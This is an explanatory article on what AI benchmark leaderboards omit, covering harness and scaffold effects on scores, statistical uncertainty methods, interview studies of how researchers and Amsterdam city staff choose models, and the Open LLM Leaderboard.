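# What AI benchmark leaderboards leave out: uncertainty, cost, breakdowns and reproducibility details

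## What a leaderboard shows and what lies behind a score

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their results on a shared test, called a benchmark. A benchmark is a collection of questions or problems, called items. The table usually has one row per model, sorted by a single score. Researchers use leaderboards to follow progress, and companies use them to choose a model for a job.

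In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 100% and 70.3%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The 100% appears in ARC Prize's *Results* table, in a row that covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores and attributes the gap to the software around the model.

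That software is a harness, the program that sends items to a model, collects the answers and scores them. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, which it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post about the model's predecessor. The standard harness gives every model the same bare interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

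The choice of harness changes who comes first:

| Model | Score in ARC Prize's *Results* table | Score on the standard harness, from Faisal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* defends the adapter on the grounds that commercial developers tune their harnesses to each model anyway. So the 100% is probably more useful to a customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's own tools. But a score can mislead people who do not know which harness produced it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,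 not the model*, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on a 99.9% score for GPT-6 Astra. That score came from the adapter, and the same model got 62.7% on the standard harness.

### From an item to a rank

The harness is only one of the choices that affect a score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, has examined the others, mostly using GPQA-Diamond as its example. This benchmark has 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each, and is about as simple as modern benchmarks get.

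A score depends first on which items the evaluator ran. Everyone who runs GPQA-Diamond uses the same questions, but this is not true of every benchmark. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for a model to fix, it ran only 477 of them because of infrastructure problems. A model that fixed 334 bugs would score 70% out of 477 but 67% out of 500. ARC Prize is stricter and marks unfinished tasks as wrong, according to a note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A typical leaderboard row includes the benchmark's name but not the number of items the evaluator ran.

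Next the evaluator wraps each item in a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found that each used a different prompt. The programs also differed in their default temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each next piece of text. One had a default of 0, two had 0.5 and one had 1.0. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, though with so few questions the difference could be due to chance.

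Reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers, can matter far more. On ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. More effort did not always help, since the model scored 35.2% with reasoning off, higher than at low effort. Leaderboards often print the effort level beside the model's name but seldom include the prompt or the temperature.

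For tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug, the model also needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it act repeatedly. A scaffold might let a model open files, run code, read the error message and try again. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test. When a leaderboard row names only the model, the score appears to be the model's alone, though it also depends on the scaffold.

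An open model's score can also depend on which company runs it. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on several open models through different companies, and every model's score varied from one company to another. Some companies refused requests because too many had arrived at once, and others cut answers short. On Amazon's service, gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels because the setting never reached the model. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, but for its published results it normally reruns them until the errors are gone. A reader who sees a low score for a new open model usually can't tell whether the model or the company's service caused it.

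A program, or less often a person, then scores the answers. For GPQA-Diamond, a short script looks for the letter the model chose. For SWE-bench Verified, a suite of tests runs the code the model wrote. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can shift the score considerably. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a model needs as well as on whether it finishes. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. A score of 70.3% therefore doesn't mean that the model solved 70.3% of the games.

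A run is one pass of a model over all the items of a benchmark. Because answers vary from run to run, evaluators often average several runs. Epoch AI says 8 to 32 is usual for benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond. ARC Prize uses a single run, presumably because its runs are expensive. But it ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels on each harness, and its headline figure for each harness is the best of the six scores. With the adapter, the best score came at high effort (99.9%), while maximum effort got 98.6%. That difference may well be luck, and the best of six scores tends to reflect some good luck as well as ability.

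The last step is sorting, which discards the size of the gaps between scores. In the *Results* table, GPT-6.2 is 0.05 points ahead of GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 72.44%, is 37 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 35.00%, but both gaps become a difference of one place when the column is sorted.

### Votes instead of right answers

The description above applies to static benchmark leaderboards, such as ARC Prize's, which score models on a fixed set of items. An arena leaderboard instead uses people's votes between the outputs of two unnamed models. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a visitor types a request, picks the better of two answers and only then learns which models wrote them. A statistical procedure turns the votes into a rating for each model.

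An arena has no answer key or fixed items, so the hidden details that matter include who voted, what they asked for and which procedure produced the ratings. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers changed the order of the models by applying a different rating procedure to the same votes, or changed the top model by removing a tiny fraction of the votes. It also cites work in which reordering the answer choices was enough to move models up or down static leaderboards.

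### How far off a score can be

Even if everybody agreed on the prompt, the harness and everything else, a score would still depend on which items happened to be in the benchmark. A model that gets 80% on one set of 500 questions might get 78% or 83% on another 500 of the same kind. The standard error measures the typical size of this wobble. For a score that is simply the share of items a model gets right, the formula is

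SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share right and n is the number of items. The reasoning behind it is short. Give each item a 1 if the answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The variance of one such result is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and taking the square root turns the variance back into something on the same scale as the score.

For a score of 80% on 500 items, p(1 − p) is 0.16. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00032, and the square root of that is the standard error, about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which here is 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. The 95% means that if someone repeated the exercise many times with fresh items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

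Adding questions narrows the confidence interval slowly, since halving it takes four times as many. A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has an interval of nearly 6 points either way. This is why Epoch AI could not conclude much from a spread of 74% to 80%.

Now suppose a second model scores 82% on the same 500 items. Because both models answered the same questions, the significance of the 2-point lead depends on how often they disagreed, and the large overlap between their intervals doesn't settle it. The second model got 10 more items right. If it solved 12 that the first model missed and missed 2 that the first model solved, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, and the lead is hard to attribute to chance. If those counts were 70 and 60, the standard error would be about 2.3 points and the lead would mean very little. The leaderboard would look the same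 in both cases, and only item-level results, the record of each model's answer and score on every item, would show the difference.

The formula assumes that every item is either right or wrong, so it does not fit ARC-AGI-3, where a model can earn partial credit for a game. It also breaks down at the top of the scale, where a score of 100% gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. A better guide there is the common rule of thumb that, after n items without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.6% for 500 items. No interval of this kind covers the evaluator's choices, and those choices, not the selection of games, account for the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores.

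### What a row leaves out

A bare score leaves out four kinds of information. Uncertainty is how much the score might change with different items or another run. Cost is the money spent to get the answers. Breakdowns are separate results for each subject, type of failure, language or group of people. Reproducibility details are whatever another person would need to get the same score, such as the prompt, settings, harness and versions of everything used.

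Researchers have raised these complaints before. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued in 2020 that a ranking on a single metric can be a poor guide to what its users value. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight researchers, and seven wanted leaderboards to show cost.

Some leaderboards now report more than a score. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, also reports the cost and the amount of text generated per task. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, the same as the older GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. The index alone doesn't show that difference in cost. The firm also gives results for the separate tests. GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Claude Fable 5.2 overall but first on a test of scientific research workflows and on another of building interactive 3D scenes,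 so a laboratory or a game studio might reasonably prefer it.

ARC Prize plots score against cost per task, and for GPT-6 Astra both depended on the harness. The best run on the standard harness cost $26,098, while the best run with the adapter scored 37 points higher and cost $18,817. ARC Prize is also unusually open about its method. It publishes its harness code, the configuration for each model, and move-by-move replays of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

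With only one run at each setting, nobody can still tell how much a score would change if ARC Prize tested the same model again. Its testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs each cost at least $17,332. Outsiders cannot repeat the official test exactly because ARC Prize keeps its scoring games private so that developers cannot train models on them. Outsiders can run the same harness on the public games, but those are harder, and ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 15 points between scores on the two sets as good agreement.

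## Interviews with researchers and city staff about what leaderboards lack

A few research teams have asked people who choose between AI models what they need from a leaderboard. Sadeghi and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada asked most directly, interviewing eight computer science researchers for a May 2026 study. Three worked in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests language models, two in human–computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computers, and two in computer systems and privacy. The eighth worked in an interdisciplinary area, which the study doesn't name to protect the person's anonymity. Five were PhD students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student.

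### What the Waterloo researchers asked for

The interviews were semi-structured and lasted 30 to 45 minutes each. The interviewer had a list of main questions but could follow up freely on the answers. He asked how the person had last chosen a model, whether a leaderboard had ever influenced a decision, and what leaderboards leave out. He also showed each person a visual guide to arena and static benchmark leaderboards.

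The same researcher then studied the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis. He labeled passages that seemed important with short codes and grouped the codes into broader themes, which produced 210 coded passages, 71 codes and six themes. Many interview studies have a second person code the same material to check whether the two agree, but reflexive thematic analysis skips this step because it treats coding as interpretation. The counts below are therefore one person's reading of who said what, though he sent each participant a summary to correct.

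| Request | Participants out of 8 | Did the interview guide mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 7 | Yes |
| Separate results by task or domain | 5 | Yes |
| Who the voters on an arena are | 4 | No |
| Confidence intervals | No count given | Yes |
| Failure and hallucination rates | No count given | Only as "reliability" |
| Latency (how long an answer takes) | No count given | Yes, as a reason to pick a lower-ranked model |
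| Energy use | No count given | No |
| Provenance (who built the model) | No count given | No |
| Fairness metrics | None reported | Yes |
| Reproducibility details | None reported | Yes |

One of the NLP researchers called cost the most important omission. Cost came up as a reason for choosing a model in five of the eight interviews. One systems researcher used free versions of most models and paid for a single subscription. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend that leaderboards include the cost per query, though this is harder to determine than it sounds.

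The people who wanted breakdowns disagreed about how detailed they should be. One asked for separate scores for maths, coding and multilingual tasks. Another thought even a category such as "vision" was too broad to mean much. The four who asked about voters wanted to know who was producing the ratings, and one of them worried that voters from particular regions or cultures could skew an arena's results.

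Leaderboards had little influence on which model most of the group chose. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and one NLP researcher estimated that 90% of use came from recommendations. A systems researcher chose ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular in the lab. People tended to stay with a model that worked well enough, often from one project to the next. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study.

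The pressure to use a top model varied by field. All three NLP researchers said that peer reviewers expect comparisons with the best available models. The HCI and systems researchers felt no such pressure. Reviewers had asked one participant why a study didn't use a larger model, when the lab could not afford to run one. A cost column might help someone in that position choose a model and justify the choice.

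### Prompted and unprompted answers

The interview guide weakens some of these findings. In one of the last main questions, the interviewer asked what information people wished leaderboards provided. He also had a follow-up that listed confidence intervals, cost per query, task-specific breakdowns, fairness metrics and reproducibility information as examples. He used follow-ups when they seemed useful, and the published study doesn't show who heard this one. Some of the seven people who asked for cost information may therefore have been agreeing with a suggestion.

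Prompting can't explain all the responses, though. The interviewer's list also included fairness metrics and reproducibility information, but Sadeghi and colleagues report no request for either. If people had simply agreed to whatever the interviewer named, both should have come up. The worry about regional and cultural bias is close to a fairness request, but it concerned the voters on an arena, not how well a model serves different groups. The closest to a request for reproducibility details came from a systems researcher new to leaderboards, who wanted a user manual explaining how they work. Someone else may have raised these topics without it appearing in the published results, but readers can't check because the transcripts are not public.

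None of the eight interviewees pressed for reproducibility details, perhaps because most of them tried models on their own work before committing to one and so had little reason to repeat somebody else's test. The details matter more to people who run evaluations or want to check a developer's claims, and none of the eight was interviewed in that role. The lack of requests is therefore only weak evidence that the details are unimportant.

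The requests for voter information, energy use and provenance are more convincing in one respect, because the interview guide did not mention them. Interviewees' accounts of their own past choices support the request for cost. The guide did mention confidence intervals, no such accounts support that request, and there is no count of how many people made it.

### Distrusting rankings and using them anyway

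The main finding of the Waterloo study, which Sadeghi and colleagues call a paradox, is that participants distrusted leaderboard rankings but kept using them as rough guides. Seven knew that companies can tune models to do well on a fixed benchmark, and five said that votes on arenas might be manipulated. But one participant described a ranking as a kind of "prior", a starting guess that narrows the search before any testing.

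Somebody who distrusts a ranking's exact order can still sensibly take the top ten models and test them. Suppose a ranking of 100 models is often wrong by five places or so. It would be a poor way to choose between the first model and the third, but a good way to avoid spending a week on the eightieth. Sadeghi and colleagues similarly describe rankings as shared reference points that cut down an overwhelming number of options.

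It is unclear how many participants distrusted rankings but kept using them. According to the study's text, all eight did, but its tally lists only six with that attitude and only three who used leaderboards as a filter. The claim about all eight is also hard to reconcile with the five participants who had barely heard of leaderboards and the HCI researcher who had never checked a ranking.

The interviewer may also have encouraged some of the distrust. As one of his main questions, he asked everyone whether they knew that small changes to a benchmark or a rating procedure can flip the order of the models, and he explained recent findings to those who didn't. The only unanimous result needs similar caution. All eight interviewees preferred arenas to static leaderboards, partly because votes on real requests are easier to understand than benchmark scores, but for the five newcomers this must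 have been close to a first impression.

### Eight people, and what they said they do

Eight interviews can reveal complaints that nobody had thought of, but they are too few to measure how common a complaint is. If the eight had been a random sample of computer science researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the share who want to see costs would run from 47% to almost 100%. For breakdowns by task, it would run from 24% to 91%. (These intervals use the exact binomial distribution because the simple standard error formula is unreliable for so few people.) The difference between seven requests and five is therefore almost no evidence of which is more popular in general.

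The sample was not random either. The interviewer, a master's student in NLP who regularly used leaderboards, recruited through Waterloo's computer science department and participants' contacts, and he already knew some of the people he interviewed. He interviewed no professors and nobody from a company. Students and postdocs often have small budgets, so they might well care more about cost than a company's engineers would. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not generalise, and they call for larger surveys.

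They also acknowledge that what people say about their habits may differ from what they do. Published research offers some direct evidence of behaviour, because scientists who test language models usually have to name the ones they used. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) reports an experiment on understanding robot software. The team chose models almost entirely by their rank on Arena's leaderboard, taking the top ten and dropping one that OpenAI had withdrawn. It tested the other nine at their default settings.

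Other researchers give much vaguer reasons. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of studies that use language models as measuring instruments, found that researchers did not consistently report which model they used. When they justified how they set up a study, they often relied on intuition or on examples that may not apply elsewhere. These findings fit the Waterloo accounts of choosing by word of mouth better than they fit careful reading of leaderboards, though researchers who didn't explain their choice may have done either.

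### Staff at the City of Amsterdam

City employees in Amsterdam raised a more basic problem, saying they could not tell what the scores meant. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 city employees, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers. The August 2026 study was part of an effort to help Dutch public bodies choose language models.

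Even technically skilled staff found existing leaderboards hard to navigate because there was too much technical information to filter. They struggled to connect a benchmark score to their own work and were often unfamiliar with specific benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The Waterloo participants outside NLP had the same trouble, and one couldn't say what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU would mean. This is probably the most solid finding in either study, since two quite different groups agreed on it.

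The Amsterdam staff also said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model and overlook one that might work equally well in practice and suit the city's other values better. This seems to contradict the Waterloo researchers, who described treating rankings as rough guides. One explanation is that policymakers who don't know what a score measures have little to go on except which score is higher. They may have no basis for deciding, as an expert can, that a two-point lead is irrelevant.

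It is difficult to know how many of the 18 felt this way, because Samson and colleagues spend only a few paragraphs on the interviews and give no counts or interview questions. The remark about picking the top model was also a prediction, and nobody observed people choosing. The team may have been receptive to it because a tendency to pick the top scorer would hinder Gornishka's work, which is meant to promote the adoption of more diverse open-source models, according to the programme for Gornishka and Samson's (2025) talk, *Evaluating the alignment of LLMs to Dutch societal values*.

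The interviews were one of three sources for the city's project. The team also assembled an advisory board of nine internal experts, including a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer. In a questionnaire, seven of them first named the values they cared about in their own words, then rated ten values from a list. This order partly avoids the prompting problem in the Waterloo study. Inclusion rated highest, with six of the seven giving it the maximum, and five gave the maximum to factuality. Cost averaged only 3.7 out of 5, well below its importance at Waterloo, perhaps because city employees don't pay for a model personally.

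A survey of 429 users of the city's internal chatbot produced yet another order. They put quality and factuality far ahead and rated sustainability and inclusion much lower than the board had. Samson and colleagues suggest that these users may not yet be aware of the wider risks, but they could also know about the risks and still rank them lower because they want correct answers. The team mostly used the survey to check that it had missed nothing important, so the final list of measurements follows the board's priorities more than the users'.

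### A leaderboard for people who do not know the benchmarks

The result was the City of Amsterdam's *Dutch LLM Overview*, a public table of more than 30 models, all tested in Dutch. It shows each model's licence and how much its developer discloses about the training data. It gives energy use and cost per thousand prompts, bias by age, disability, gender and origin, and ratings for factuality and honesty. Each column has a plain-language explanation beside it, with sample questions. A question mark means that a measurement is missing or unreliable. Closed models have one for energy use because outsiders can't measure the computers they run on.

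Factuality is the average score on three multiple-choice tests of 100 questions each, machine-translated into Dutch and adjusted for question difficulty. Honesty in this table covers only whether a model acknowledges that it cannot know or do something. The team wrote 530 prompts to test this, including questions about recent events, questions with a false premise and requests for a video from a model that can only write text. Three language models judge the answers, and the honesty score is the share of prompts on which the model acknowledged its limits.

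The site turns both scores into ratings from 1 to 5, so that readers do not have to interpret a decimal. Results for four of the models show what this does:

| Model | Factuality score | Factuality rating | Honesty score | Honesty rating | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.14 | 1 | $0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 4 | 0.43 | 3 | $1.55 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 4 | 0.21 | 2 | $0.46 |
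| Mistral Small 24B | 0.70 | 3 | 0.41 | 3 | $0.15 |

(The paper gives costs in dollars and the website gives the same figures in euros, so one of the currency signs is presumably a slip.)

A ranking by factuality alone would put GPT-5 first. When the other columns are included, Mistral Small looks like a good choice for a city, since it is nearly as accurate as GPT-5, far more likely to admit ignorance, and costs about a tenth as much as GPT-4o. Four models in Samson and colleagues' full results have lower honesty scores than GPT-5, although they call GPT-5's score the lowest of all the models they tested. It is still a poor score for the most factual model in the table. The researchers ran every model with its reasoning off or at the lowest available level, so GPT-5 might have done better at its usual settings.

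Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small differ by 0.01 on factuality, which is far too little to mean anything with 300 questions, yet one is rated 4 and the other 3. GPT-5 leads Mistral Large 3 by 0.05, but they get the same rating. A reader who sees only the ratings can't tell whether a model is near the edge of a category or in the middle, and the ratings come without confidence intervals. Samson and colleagues reasonably argue that a difference of one percentage point rarely matters to a government, but rounding to five levels magnifies some differences of that size.

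A single rating can also hide the kind of breakdown that five of the Waterloo researchers wanted. GPT-4o's honesty score of 0.43 is an average of very different results. The model acknowledged the problem in 70% of prompts with a false premise but in only 4% of those that required narrow expert knowledge. The 4% figure would matter a good deal to a city department that wants help with specialised regulations.

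The website's bias labels can also mislead. SmolLM3 is labelled as having "very high" age bias because it chose a stereotypical answer in 7% of questions, while Llama 3.1 is labelled as having "very low" disability bias at the same rate. The labels seem to depend on how the models compare with each other on each characteristic. The worst score was 7% for age and 27% for disability. A policymaker who reads only the labels could easily conclude that SmolLM3's age bias is much worse than Llama 3.1's disability bias.

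Samson and colleagues recommend using the overview to draw up a shortlist, then testing on the actual task. They report no experiment on whether using it leads staff to choose differently or better. The staff's complaints suggest that adding columns to a leaderboard is not enough, because people who already find the table overwhelming may ignore the new columns and go back to picking the biggest number.

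### Larger studies of how people choose models

The Waterloo researchers' habit of using scores to narrow their options also appears in a somewhat larger Stanford study. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight in research, eight in products and three in policy. Several people coded the transcripts and discussed their disagreements, which makes the results less dependent on one analyst's reading. The team again recruited partly through personal networks, and 16 of the 19 interviewees were men.

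All three groups used benchmarks to compare models. A low score could stop a model from being released, but a high score didn't guarantee that anyone would use it. One software developer had never seen a company make a critical launch decision because of a benchmark. In research, however, a higher score could be enough by itself, and one participant said that an academic paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. The NLP researchers at Waterloo described the same pressure.

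The product and policy staff thought that public benchmarks tested the wrong things. A medical AI researcher had found that scores on multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to performance in a clinic. An engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a bad way to compare the health of two people. Reporting a confidence interval or a price would not make such a test more relevant, though separate results for each task might help readers see which parts, if any, resemble their own work.

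Surveys of developers reach many more people than interviews do but reveal less about leaderboards. In May 2026, Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, commissioned the research firm SlashData to survey developers. The 1,494 developers covered gave cost and privacy as their top reasons for choosing a model, according to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*. The finding on cost agrees with the Waterloo interviews and comes from nearly 200 times as many people. None of the requests reported at Waterloo concerned privacy, possibly because people don't think of it as something a leaderboard could show. Privacy depends largely on where a model runs and who can see the data, neither of which affects a benchmark score.

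In *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026), a survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, 40% of respondents said that cost regularly shapes how ambitiously they use AI, and another 36% said it sometimes does. This supports the Waterloo result on cost only indirectly, because it concerns how much people use AI, not which model they pick.

Download figures record behaviour rather than opinions, and they differ sharply from leaderboard rankings. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) lists the most downloaded language models on Hugging Face, a website that distributes open models, as of September 30, 2025. GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, was first with 11.6 million downloads. Meta's OPT-125M, also very small and old, was second, and no model in the top ten had more than 32 billion parameters, a moderate size for an open model. Automated software tests and teaching probably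 account for many of these downloads, so the figures don't show which models people consider best. But they suggest that a great deal of use goes to small, cheap and familiar models, and a ranking by score does little to help anyone choose among them.

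## The Open LLM Leaderboard: how certain first place is

Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 because its researchers could not reproduce the scores that developers published for their models. Many scores came without code, or from prompts chosen to favor the model. So the company tested open models itself, giving every model the same questions in the same order. The second version launched in June 2024. The launch post, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, reports that the leaderboard had more than 2 million visitors in the previous ten months.

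The second version ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks, which replaced older ones that had become too easy or had leaked into training data. The new benchmarks cover expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), long puzzles such as murder mysteries (MuSR), competition mathematics (the hardest part of MATH), following instructions (IFEval) and a mix of reasoning tasks (BBH). Before averaging, Hugging Face rescaled each score so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100, which can change the ranking. For example, if one model gets 0 on a free-response test and 52 on a test with two choices per question, and another gets 10 and 40, the first has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But guessing would get about 50 on the two-choice test, so both models' scores on it are close to 0 after rescaling, and the second model moves ahead.

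Hugging Face has since retired the leaderboard, as burtenshaw announced on the site in March 2025. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models for it in all, according to the company's *OpenEvals* page, and the second version's results table has about 4,580 rows. Much of the item-level data is still public, so statisticians still use it.

A month before the retirement notice, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its software had marked some correct MATH answers wrong. Some models moved more than 200 places, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. The methods below would not have detected that error.

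### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 items and model B scores 77%. Item-level results show where the 3-point gap comes from:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 40 |
| A wrong | 25 | 75 |

On 435 items the models were both right or both wrong, and these contribute nothing to the gap. It comes from the other 65, where A alone was right on 40 and B alone on 25. To get a standard error, give each item +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 otherwise. The average of these 500 numbers is 0.03, which is the 3-point gap. Their variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

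65/500 − 0.03² = 0.1291

Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a paired standard error of 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.15 to 6.15 points, which just includes zero, so A's lead could be due to chance.

A reader who has only the two scores has to treat them as if the models had answered different questions. The variances of the two scores then add, so the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points and the interval runs from about −2.1 to 8.1.

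Pairing helps because models tend to find the same items hard. If the 500 items happen to be difficult ones, both scores drop and the gap hardly changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision and recommends the paired method wherever it is practicable. A leaderboard would not even have to publish every answer. If r is the correlation between the two models' item scores, then

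SE_paired = sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

so publishing r for each pair of models would be enough. In the example r is 0.62.

The same figures show how big the benchmark would need to be. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of items must then be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

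where V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. With V at 0.129 and a gap of 0.03, that comes to about 1,130 items, more than twice what the benchmark has. Miller gets 969 for a 3-point gap under slightly different assumptions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this formula to item-level results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The first dataset covers five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks from the leaderboard's first version. Comparing every pair of models on each benchmark gives 40 comparisons. In 11 of them, the benchmark had too few questions to resolve the gap between the two models. These 11 included every gap of 2 points or less, some of the gaps between 2 and 5 points, and none above 5.

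On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the top ten failed. A larger gap did not always need fewer items. The 1.88-point gap between fifth and sixth place needed about 5,800, while the 0.91-point gap between seventh and eighth needed only about 4,600, because the fifth and sixth models' results differed from each other far more often.

Kotawala's standard requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for ordinary statistical significance. Gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark with 10,042 items. One standard statistical test gives this gap a p-value of 0.049, and another gives 0.054. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The lead is therefore significant under one test but not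 the other, and HellaSwag has only about half the items that Kotawala's standard requires for a gap of this size.

### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far treat every item as a separate draw. But many benchmarks have several questions about the same passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. The tenth question about a passage therefore adds less information than the first. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

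SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − m)(s_j − m)

Here s_i is the score on item i, m is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If the model does well on some whole groups and badly on others, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

When Miller tested an Anthropic model on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. The correction nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, but raised it by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

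When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro items by their 14 subjects, the number of failed gaps rose from four to six out of nine. The fourth-place model led the fifth by 6.61 points, a gap that would take only 432 items to confirm if the items were independent. Because most of that lead came from a few subjects, the correction raised the number to 13,621, more than MMLU-Pro has.

Whether to group by subject depends on what the reader wants to know. The 6.61-point lead is solid for these exact 14 subjects, but much less so as a guide to other subjects, because 14 is a small sample. Kotawala also tried other ways of grouping the items, and between five and nine of the nine gaps failed. All nine failed when items were grouped by difficulty, but that grouping is hard to justify, since nobody builds a benchmark by picking a few difficulty levels at random.

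### Very small benchmarks

All these intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals work badly on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tens of thousands of small benchmarks for which they knew the model's true ability, then counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true ability 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller benchmarks.

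Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for right-or-wrong results. It works even for perfect scores, where the usual standard error is zero. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every level of ability as equally likely and then updates on the results. It gives nearly the same range.

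A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model is better than another. If every size of gap between A and B was equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is better is about 97%. The 95% interval still includes zero because it leaves out only 2.5% at each end, and about 3% of the probability lies below zero.

Miller's paper and the one by Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest, because both accept the usual formula for uncertainty on benchmarks with thousands of items. That formula works for MMLU-Pro's overall score, but it may well be unreliable when a leaderboard scores many small categories of a large benchmark separately.

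### Why the winner is a special case

Giving every model its own interval still doesn't settle whether the top model is the best. A 95% interval contains the true score about 95% of the time for a model picked in advance, but the leader is picked because it scored highest, and good luck makes a top score more likely.

Ten models with the same long-run accuracy of 80% would each have a standard error of 1.8 points on a 500-item test. If their sampling errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 82.8%. The inflation would be smaller in practice because models tend to fail on the same items, but the winner's score would still be too high on average, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

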